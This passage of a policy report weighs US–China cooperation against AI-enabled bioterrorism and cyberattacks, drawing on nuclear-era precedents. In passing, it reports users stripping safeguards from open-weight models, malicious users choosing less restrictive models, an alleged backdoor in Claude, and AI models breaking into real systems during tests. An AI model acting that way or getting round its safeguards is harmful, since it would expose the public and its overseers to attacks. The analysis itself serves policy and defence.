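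In the second case, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. American scientists had thought that seismographs could detect underground explosions as small as 5 kilotons, but by January 1959 new data had raised that threshold to about 20 kilotons. American negotiators now wanted many more monitoring stations or inspections. In April 1961, American intelligence concluded that the Soviets probably hadn't cheated, because getting caught would have hurt them too much. But officials still feared that they might cheat in future, and in June Khrushchev insisted on no more than three inspections a year. By then both governments were preparing to blame each other for failure. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September.

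The third negotiation succeeded. The United States had been planning a shared NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would bring West Germany closer to having a bomb. Between 1964 and 1966 the two governments agreed on terms that preserved the existing arrangements in Europe and denied West Germany its own nuclear weapons. This agreement made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible.

McDonnell's conclusions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. He began with seven possible factors and kept the three that best matched success and failure across three cases. With so few cases, some factors could have matched by chance. The testing pause also fits his conclusions poorly. McDonnell thinks the United States stood to gain more, because a pause would have preserved its lead, and he finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed one. American officials disagreed at the time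 about who would benefit, and that uncertainty may have made it easier for both governments to begin the pause.

He advises that inspections should catch cheating in time without becoming a way to gather intelligence, which is close to Coe and Vaynman's advice. He also names nuclear safety and security as an area where neither side need gain disproportionately. But China was refused PALs, which shows that whether one side would gain disproportionately depends on the technology.

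Ding's emphasis on trust needs a similar qualification. Rivals reached many nuclear agreements at times of intense distrust, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. Their arms control treaties were generally narrow, often covering a single type of weapon, but had strong verification. Inspectors can count missiles without trusting their hosts, but sharing complex technology depends much more on trust because nobody can check what a foreign engineer has learned from a conversation.

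### Four tests

Together, the nuclear and biological records suggest four tests of whether rivals can cooperate on a risk. Neither Ding nor McDonnell proposed these tests, which are this report's own summary.

One factor was whether each side would be harmed if the other failed. A rogue Soviet launch would have hurt both the United States and the Soviet Union. Ding explains in an interview with Schmidt Sciences that a shared reputation can have a similar effect. Nuclear plant operators formed a world association after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster because one company's accident damages confidence in all of them. They share incident data privately, which makes poor performers more willing to report.

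How much a country could gain by cheating in secret, and whether the other side could detect it, matters most for limits on weapons. The attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because American officials thought that cheating would bring large gains and that inspectors would detect very little of it.

One factor is separability, meaning whether a state can give help without giving away capabilities. The state asking for help can also give away information, because a request for advice can reveal as much as the answer. A Soviet request for advice about the filters at the Sverdlovsk anthrax plant, for example, could have exposed the weapons work there. Sharing an AI safety method can likewise give away capabilities if the method also makes models more capable.

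Sharing depends partly on **ease of transfer**, meaning whether the help can be passed on without long contact. A sample, a warning or a simple idea can reach a rival quickly, but skills usually can't.

The record has at least one success and one failure for each test.

| Test | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared harm | Smallpox eradication, because the disease could spread back from any country that still had it | Open Skies, because each government saw the other as the main threat |
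| Reward for cheating | Limits on battleships between the world wars, because spies could count the ships | The nuclear testing pause, because small underground explosions seemed easy to hide |
| Separability | The idea of a PAL, which told Moscow little about American warheads | Advanced PALs for China, which might have told Beijing a lot |
| Ease of transfer | Sabin's polio vaccine, which Soviet scientists could grow and test themselves | Advanced PALs for Pakistan, which would have needed close work between engineers who distrusted each other |

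Most of these cases had several causes, so the table shows where each test mattered but doesn't prove that it decided the outcome. For example, the law was also an obstacle to giving Pakistan PALs, and propaganda contributed to the failure of Open Skies.

Shared harm seems closest to a necessary condition for cooperation, but it is clearly not sufficient. At the 1986 academy meeting in Moscow, the scientists agreed that both countries would suffer if biological weapons spread, while the Soviet government was building more of them. The reward for cheating matters less when one state gives another advice that the recipient would want to follow anyway. Whether a state can share safety technology without giving away weapons knowledge can depend on how much detail it provides, since Washington could describe a lock in a speech without explaining how to build it into a warhead.

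Of the factors that affect whether rivals share a safety technology, ease of transfer is the one they can do most to change. American and Russian engineers could work together on complex devices in the late 1990s because they had been visiting each other's laboratories since 1992.

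## Can rivals cooperate to stop terrorists using AI to make biological weapons?

Specialists in both the United States and China often rank misuse by non-state actors first among the AI risks their governments could tackle together. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it the "clearest opportunity for early cooperation" and suggests starting with biological misuse and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Xiao Qian is deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2019 the centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have run a Track II (unofficial) dialogue on AI between experts and former officials. On the American side, Chan makes a similar case in *AI risks from non-state actors*.

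Cooperation here is attractive because neither government would have to hold back its own AI. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant who replied to Chan, says the aim would be to keep the most dangerous capabilities from third parties. Biological attack is probably the strongest example, because a contagious disease could reach both countries no matter who released it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says Xi Jinping does not want another pandemic to start in China.

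Officials have used similar language. The chair's statement at a Chinese-hosted AI conference in July 2026 called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. In September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington was open to discussing "avoiding shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. But a government can agree that terrorists are dangerous without committing to do anything about it. American and Soviet scientists agreed in 1986 that biological weapons should not reach third parties, and little joint action followed.

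### How much AI helps a novice

The urgency depends partly on how much AI helps people with little training in biology. On computer-based tasks, it helps them a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, using eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets the experts had attempted. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices probably weren't getting the most out of them.

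The effect in the laboratory was much smaller. In the largest public trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that resembled parts of virology research (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%), but the AI group got further on most of the intermediate steps.

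Too few people in either group finished for the trial to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The trial is also more than a year old. The need for tacit knowledge, which made advanced nuclear locks hard to pass on, may hold back an untrained terrorist too, but it was not these novices' only obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. That doesn't prove that novices using them would succeed in the lab, but it makes the 2025 result much less reassuring. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals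 against relying on inexperience as a safeguard.

People with basic university training in biology may be more worrying than novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, they may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

The most developed proposal doesn't involve AI models at all. Someone who designs a dangerous organism on a computer still has to make it, and laboratories commonly buy custom DNA and RNA from specialised suppliers. A supplier that checks its orders may be able to stop a dangerous one, whichever AI model the customer used. A check has several steps:

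1. The customer submits a genetic sequence.
2. Software compares it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether anything about them is suspicious.
4. Staff review any order that raises concern.
5. The supplier fills, delays or refuses the order. Under stricter rules, it also keeps a record and reports suspicious orders to the authorities.

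According to ChinaTalk, checking customers is harder than checking the sequences they order. China may have an advantage here because it already verifies the identity of most of its population for other purposes.

ChinaTalk reports that firms with roughly 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity voluntarily screen orders. But capacity is a misleading measure of protection, because a terrorist may need only one order and can place it with any firm that doesn't screen, however small.

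Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of 100 DNA suppliers screen orders well and 10 don't screen at all. A buyer who approaches five at random has about a 42% chance of reaching at least one that doesn't screen, if the others refuse the order but tell nobody. If the first refusal leads police to stop the buyer, the chance falls to 10%. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can always get the order filled, even if only one remains. These are the chances of obtaining the DNA, which is only one of the things an attacker would need.

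The example shows why suppliers should report suspicious orders as well as refuse them. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The example also supports another of its goals, which is for public information to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily identify the careless suppliers. Rival governments would work against that goal if they published every supplier's record to prove their good behaviour. They could instead publish national totals and exchange the details privately.

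China has about 34% of the world's synthetic DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, so even perfect screening in the United States would leave a determined buyer with many others to try.

### American and Chinese rules in late 2026

Under a White House policy issued on 5 November 2026, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must use a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The machines must not run any job that a verified service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

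The rules take full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Offenders can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The previous framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Biological Weapons Convention's yearly declarations had the same weakness.

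The policy leaves a large gap in defences against terrorism, because terrorists are unlikely to have federal research funding. It will affect other buyers only if suppliers decide to screen everyone, and a company with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for that. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes three American specialists who welcome it or accept the need for screening but see other problems. Kevin Esvelt of MIT finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

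Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the commerce secretary to write binding regulations, and the House has a narrower bill. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. In mid-November NTI was still urging legislators to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

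China had no mandatory national system for screening DNA orders when ChinaTalk reviewed its rules, shortly before the two governments met in September. Article 63 of its Biosecurity Law requires officials to strengthen monitoring of people who obtain or create organisms and toxins usable for bioterrorism. The article does not mention DNA orders, but officials could treat it as grounds for screening them. A BGI company and GenScript, two of the largest DNA suppliers with links to China, belong to an international consortium whose members promise to screen orders and customers, but the consortium can't compel non-members to do so.

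### Acting separately

The two countries can screen DNA orders without bargaining over every step. ChinaTalk distinguishes "contingent" cooperation, which works only if both sides act together, from "demonstrated" cooperation, where each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other the evidence. Arms limits are contingent, because a country that keeps its promise while its rival cheats becomes weaker. A country that screens orders gains some protection whatever its rival does.

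The two governments would still benefit from a common baseline covering which sequences to check, how long an order must be before it is screened, and what to ask customers. They would also need a figure to report. The share of suppliers that have passed an outside test is easy to calculate, but many tiny firms can distort it. The share of orders screened measures coverage better, but companies don't like to disclose their order data.

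Some officials may worry that strict rules would help the other country's biotechnology industry. The effect is probably small, because ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years. Trade could even help spread the rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American market-access requirements could lead suppliers elsewhere to adopt screening without a treaty. However, a Chinese supplier might apply American standards only to its American orders, and the requirements would not affect suppliers that sell only in their own country.

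### Safeguards on AI models and open weights

Other proposals would stop an AI model from giving dangerous help. They cover both general-purpose systems such as chatbots and biological AI models, which developers train on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. A developer can test a model before release, train it to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use it. Chan wants the two countries to agree on common guidelines to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users choose models from the less restrictive country. Leading Chinese models match Western ones on tests of dual-use biological ability, but ChinaTalk reports that their safeguards are significantly less effective.

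Experts from rival countries have agreed on the outline of a response. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of a dialogue with American, Chinese and Russian participants, and organisations from all three countries endorsed it. INHR advises governments to routinely test highly capable models for safety and to focus first on abilities that could lead to harm on a global scale. Governments would also need to decide what to do when a model has those abilities.

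That decision is hardest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. Users can run these models themselves and alter them to remove their safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

An equal restriction on open-weight models would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because China's AI industry depends more on open releases. Beijing could also easily see an American proposal to restrict open weights on biosecurity grounds as another attempt to slow down a competitor. Xiao notes that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models and open-weight systems, and that Bessent has floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

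But China's open models are a danger to China too. Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that the risks from open models are not confined to any one state, and an attacker in China could use a Chinese model as easily as one in America could. Beijing therefore has its own reasons to want some limits. INHR suggests that governments consider restricting the weights of certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. This would probably be easier to negotiate than a rule for all powerful models, because it would not affect most of China's open releases. But it would also not cover general-purpose models, the kind that helped the novices in the trials.

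Open releases also affect how developers in the other country judge risk. Reflection, an American company, tested whether its new model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in a hypothetical planning exercise (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The trial was small and the results were not statistically significant, so Reflection treated them as one input among several.

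Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model achieves less if people can already use a similar one. It works badly as a rule for every developer. If each new model is only 10% more dangerous than the last, no single release looks like a big step, but after seven releases the danger has nearly doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). A fixed threshold in both countries would prevent this if it were adopted before any model crossed it.

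Zheng doubts that two countries could do enough alone, since developers elsewhere can also copy and release powerful models. He would extend any American–Chinese understanding through the United Nations.

### Exchanging warnings

The two governments could also warn each other about particular people. Chan suggests sharing what malicious users tried to do with AI models, how they behaved and who they might be. Washington and Beijing have shared limited information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before. INHR recommends that each government name an official technical contact point. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes a proposed alert system for AI incidents, which might carry some of these warnings.

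Warnings would be most useful for suspicious DNA orders, because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another abroad, or split an order so that no company sees the whole. But governments are likely to stay silent about these orders, because none likes to publicize its potential bioterrorists. ChinaTalk thinks China is especially inclined to hide biosecurity failures. ChinaTalk expects each country to deal with its own suspicious customers privately at first.

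One possible compromise is a system that covers only customers whom a supplier in one country has refused and who seem likely to try a supplier in the other. Even then, the governments would have to agree on who counts as a terrorist and trust each other not to use the system against political opponents.

### What NTI and its Chinese partner agreed

The clearest sign of agreement on biological misuse is a joint statement by NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which grew out of Track II talks. Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary-general, and Jaime Yassif, an NTI vice president, signed it. The two organisations call on the international community to:

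- treat the prevention of non-state misuse of biology as a shared priority;
- join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those involving AI;
- invest in technical safeguards for AI in biology;
- pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders and of customers, in line with each country's laws and practices;
- help experts to write joint standards for overseeing dual-use research;
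- develop rules against "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which both organisations say nobody should ever create;
- keep training new biosecurity specialists through exchanges and workshops.

The fourth item is the most concrete. Neither country yet required all its suppliers to screen, so the two organisations were asking for more than either government had done. The wording about domestic law lets each government choose its own version of the requirement, which makes the proposal easier to accept but also makes the two systems more likely to differ.

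The statement isn't binding. NTI and CACDA can't pass laws, inspect suppliers or hand over intelligence, and their agreement is weak evidence of what their governments will do. They also left out the hardest subjects: open-weight models, exchanges of warnings about suspects, and state weapons programmes.

Track II talks can still help prepare for official negotiations. If officials decide to negotiate, they will have a definition of a suspicious order to start from and will know which wording the other side's experts could accept. Experts can also keep talking when official contact stops. The two governments held no formal AI dialogue for more than two years after May 2024. Xiao thinks the main obstacles to cooperation on misuse are political rather than technical, and warns that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet.

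### The four tests

All four proposals do well on shared harm, because either country could be the victim of an attack that began in the other. Governments may still do too little. A country with strict screening bears the whole cost but shares the protection with everyone else, so each may hope that others will do the work. The proposals differ more on the remaining tests.

| Proposal | Reward for cheating | What cooperation could reveal | Ease of transfer |
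|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Small savings for suppliers | Little, if states exchange only totals | High, because the software already exists |
| Safeguards on closed models | Moderate, since users may prefer models that refuse less | What a model can do, if states share detailed test results | Rules are easy to share; good testing needs skilled staff |
| Limits on open weights | Potentially large, in customers and influence | Abilities of models that a state decides to withhold | A rule is easy to write down, but the threshold is hard to set |
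| Warnings about suspects | Small, though silence avoids embarrassment | Intelligence sources and failures at home | High, once each side has a contact point |

DNA screening is the best option for cooperation overall. It would also help against attackers who don't use AI, so it is worth having even if the worst fears about AI prove wrong. Limits on releasing model weights openly are the worst option, mainly because a country that ignored them could gain a commercial advantage. However, its rivals could easily see a public release.

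### When one state suspects the other

Rival governments may suspect each other of running biological weapons programmes. Screening DNA orders can't show whether they are, because a government can make its own DNA or exempt its own laboratories. They can still cooperate on screening, because even a state with a secret programme, as the Soviet Union had, can want to keep biological weapons from terrorists.

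Suspicion would matter more if the two sides exchanged details. If American officials asked about an unusual order from a Chinese military laboratory, Beijing might see the question as spying. ChinaTalk therefore advises against starting with the Biological Weapons Convention or the World Health Organization, where screening could get caught up in old disputes about inspections. Beginning with just two countries would be faster, but it would postpone Zheng's problem of what to do about other countries.

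Joint threat assessments could also expose a country's weaknesses to its rivals, because an honest assessment identifies the attacks that the country could not detect quickly or treat well. Biodefence was one of the secrets Washington wanted to keep from inspectors in 2001. Even an unexpected entry on a list of sequences to screen could reveal what a country's scientists had begun to worry about.

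The two sides could limit this by starting with threats that are already public and by assessing dangers to the world in general rather than each country's own defences. For example, they could agree on a list of well-known pathogens that suppliers should check for, without discussing which vaccines either country has stockpiled. That list would miss the newest threats, including some that AI may make possible, so each government would probably keep a longer one for its own suppliers.

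## Can rivals cooperate against AI-aided cyberattacks?

Whether the United States and China can cooperate against AI-aided cyberattacks depends on the kind of attack. Both lose money to criminal hackers, but they also hack each other. Governments routinely spy through computers, whereas none admits to having biological weapons. The skills used to protect a network are much the same as those used to break into one, so neither government can give up the abilities that worry the other.

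### Four kinds of attack

- **Crime:** hacking for money, for example by stealing data or locking a company's files and demanding a ransom.
- **Sabotage:** disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water and hospitals, in peacetime.
- **Espionage:** stealing information, either for a government's own use or to help its companies.
- **Preparation for war:** gaining secret access to a rival's infrastructure so as to be able to disrupt it in a conflict.

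The four tests give different answers for each.

| Kind of attack | Shared harm | Reward for cheating | What cooperation could reveal | Ease of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | High, since gangs rob both countries | Usually small, but larger if a gang also works for the state | Some police and intelligence sources | High for warnings, lower for joint investigations |
| Sabotage | High if the damage spreads or provokes retaliation | Moderate in peacetime | Weak points in a country's own systems | High for a list of protected sites |
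| Espionage | Low, since one side gains what the other loses | Large and continuous | How each side spies and catches spies | Little to transfer except a promise |
| Preparation for war | Low, apart from the danger of accidents | Potentially decisive | Access that a state already has | A promise is easy to write but very hard to check |

Some hackers work both for governments and on their own initiative. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that allegedly hacked email inboxes for China's security services for up to $75,000 each. The prosecutors said the company also chose some targets itself and tried to sell the results to the government. If a Chinese police force were asked to help investigate such a company, it might be one of the company's customers.

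Espionage and preparation for war are also hard to tell apart, because both begin with secretly breaking into a network. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications providers, in some cases at least five years earlier. Because the networks held little worth stealing, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing for sabotage. China denied involvement, and one of its agencies blamed a criminal gang. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a private meeting, and that the Americans present took this as a tacit admission.

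### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The software lets an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself, search a target for weaknesses and learn from failed attempts. Security teams first built these tools to test their own defences. The NCSC said that attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

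The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that AI-enabled campaigns have targeted critical infrastructure organisations around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The FBI did not name the attackers. Earlier that week, the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

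Japan has the most detailed figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, up from 10 a day in September. The count excludes banks and telecommunications companies. It also includes break-ins that didn't involve AI, and companies may report a breach some time after it happens. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says AI tools powered many of the attacks but does not say what share.

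Attacks almost certainly increased, but nobody has measured how much of the increase is due to AI. It is also unclear how much of it is crime. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use the same attack software, ARTEX, so a defender who recognises it still doesn't know whether the attack is a matter for the police or for diplomats.

### Bessent's charge against Chinese models

In October 2026, hackers broke into internet-connected refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets and set off long defrosting cycles, spoiling the food. The attacks affected about 700 supermarkets and the public blood bank, according to *美财长发癫* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran's foreign minister rejected the accusation.

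On 12 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said of the attacks, "That was a Chinese model." He added that Chinese models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quotes Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor, who objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) also found no independent support for the claim. On 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, Bessent again called Chinese models "dangerous", saying that they were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later 科技日报, a Chinese state newspaper, called the French allegation a baseless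 smear in *污蔑中国AI攻击欧洲制冷系统毫无根据* (2026).

China's foreign ministry had already answered a similar charge from Britain on 4 November. It accused the NCSC of politicising cybersecurity, but also called AI cyber risk a common challenge that needs new rules under the United Nations (Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026)). In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China (Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026)).

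Bessent's claim is plausible, since anyone can download an open Chinese model. For the same reason, even if true, it would reveal very little about the Chinese government. If Washington has evidence, its most useful step would be to give the model's developer enough detail to find out which safeguards failed, so that the developer could make its next model harder to misuse.

Despite the argument, there was some common ground. Two weeks before Bessent spoke, China's security ministry had published its own warning about the French attacks. Much as the NCSC does, it advised readers to use strong passwords, keep industrial controls off the open internet and switch off remote access they didn't need.

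### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The United States and China have made one well-known agreement on hacking. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for stalled requests.

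The bargain left out espionage for national security. That summer, American officials had been dealing with the theft of records on more than 21 million people from the government's personnel office, a theft they privately blamed on China. The agreement would not have covered it, because governments on both sides regard such files as legitimate targets for spying. Whether the agreement covered a theft depended on what the state did with the stolen information, which the victim usually can't see.

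Intrusions did fall. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn*, a study of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. Their active break-ins had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, and most of it came before the agreement.

FireEye pointed to several other causes. Security companies had been publicly exposing Chinese operations since 2013. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and by August 2015 it was preparing sanctions. Xi was also fighting corruption and reorganising the armed forces, which gave him reasons to stop officers from hacking for private profit. Chinese hackers may instead have got better at hiding. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and it noted that the remaining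 groups seemed more focused and calculated.

The agreement probably helped somewhat, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the threats that produced it. Xi had reason to promise restraint because sanctions were imminent, and to keep the promise because the threat could return. American companies and intelligence agencies could also watch for violations on American networks. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they had some of the monitoring that a deal requires, without sending inspectors to China.

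The restraint didn't last. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported attempts to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies within about three weeks of the announcement. The ministerial talks met three times, and the forum that replaced them under President Trump met once, in October 2017. In November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working with China's security ministry to steal from dozens of companies, which China denied. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less goodwill to protect.

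The distinction behind the agreement has since become harder to defend. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry protested after CIA deputy director Michael Ellis called Chinese AI, semiconductor and biotechnology companies legitimate targets for espionage, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). Washington can argue that it spies on such companies for national security and doesn't pass their secrets to American competitors. But if AI is a national security matter, almost any theft from an AI company can be justified the same way.

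### What the United Nations has produced

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful attacks. They should also respond to requests for help and report software flaws responsibly. The General Assembly endorsed the norms that December.

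The same month, hackers cut power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack Britain later attributed to Russian military intelligence. The norms have no inspectors or penalties. They are meant for peacetime, so they don't directly address secret access that a state might use only in a war. Victims can cite them as an agreed standard, but this is useful mainly to a government that already has evidence and allies willing to act on it.

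The UN's most practical product is a directory of contacts, opened in May 2024. Each participating state names a diplomat and a technical specialist whom others can reach in an emergency, and UN staff send test messages to check that somebody answers. More than 110 states had joined by early 2025. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the directory has calmed any disputes, because the messages are private, but it costs little and exposes no secrets. In July 2025, UN member states agreed to create a permanent forum on cybersecurity, which would continue the directory.

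### Sharing flaws in common software

American and Chinese organisations run much of the same software, so both benefit when somebody fixes a flaw in it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals and Chinese petrol stations. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the National Security Agency had kept for its own use until somebody leaked the method of exploiting it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University now includes notification of AI vulnerabilities among the subjects for a Chinese–American communication channel.

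AI makes such sharing more useful. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Record reports that the NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers many more flaws.

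AI may also make hoarding software flaws less attractive. In a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance of not being rediscovered within five years (0.943⁵ ≈ 0.75). If AI raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 50%, the chance would fall to about 3%. A spy agency would then have much less to lose by reporting a flaw, although it might instead exploit the flaw immediately.

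Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other a list of the software flaws it knows about. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers fear that its security ministry sees the reports before anyone has fixed the software. Disclosures can also turn into accusations. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

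A more realistic arrangement is for each country to report flaws directly to the people who maintain the software. The fix then reaches everyone, and neither government has to trust the other with the flaw. The governments could also agree to give hospitals and power companies time to install a fix before publishing the details. Nobody could verify that either side had reported everything it knew, but criminals in both countries would be unable to use the flaws that were fixed.

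### Joint action against criminal groups

Police cooperation best fits the shared interest, but it tends to depend on the rivals' wider relationship. In June 2021 President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 infrastructure sectors he said should be off limits to attack, and pressed him to act against ransomware gangs in Russia. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, one of the most damaging gangs, and said it had acted on American information. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the channel soon closed. Russian courts later convicted some of the men, mainly for trading in stolen payment data.

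Washington and Beijing have sometimes pursued the same criminals separately. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, with running online scams from forced-labour compounds, and moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China rather than the United States. A Chinese agency had suggested that American government hackers stole the bitcoin. Both governments wanted to stop the scams, but each also wanted custody of the suspect or the money.

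The United States and China don't have an extradition treaty, and they define cybercrime differently. China signed the new UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Human rights groups fear that governments will use the convention to demand data on their critics. American and Chinese police could mostly avoid that problem by starting with ransomware and financial fraud, which are crimes in both countries. They could share the internet addresses of attacking servers, preserve evidence for each other and shut down machines on their own territory.

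### Keeping AI agents away from critical infrastructure

Xiao suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A broad promise never to enter a rival's power grid would fail for the reasons in the table. Access to the grid might be very valuable in a war over Taiwan, and a state could hide that access for years.

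A promise not to send AI agents into such systems without close human control would be more credible. An agent sent only to look around could accidentally shut down a water plant, and companies' AI models have already broken into real systems during tests. Xiao also warns that a rival could mistake an unintended AI cyber action for a deliberate attack. A government that wants to be able to commit sabotage in wartime still has good reason to avoid causing it by accident, much as Soviet leaders had good reason to put locks on missiles they intended to keep.

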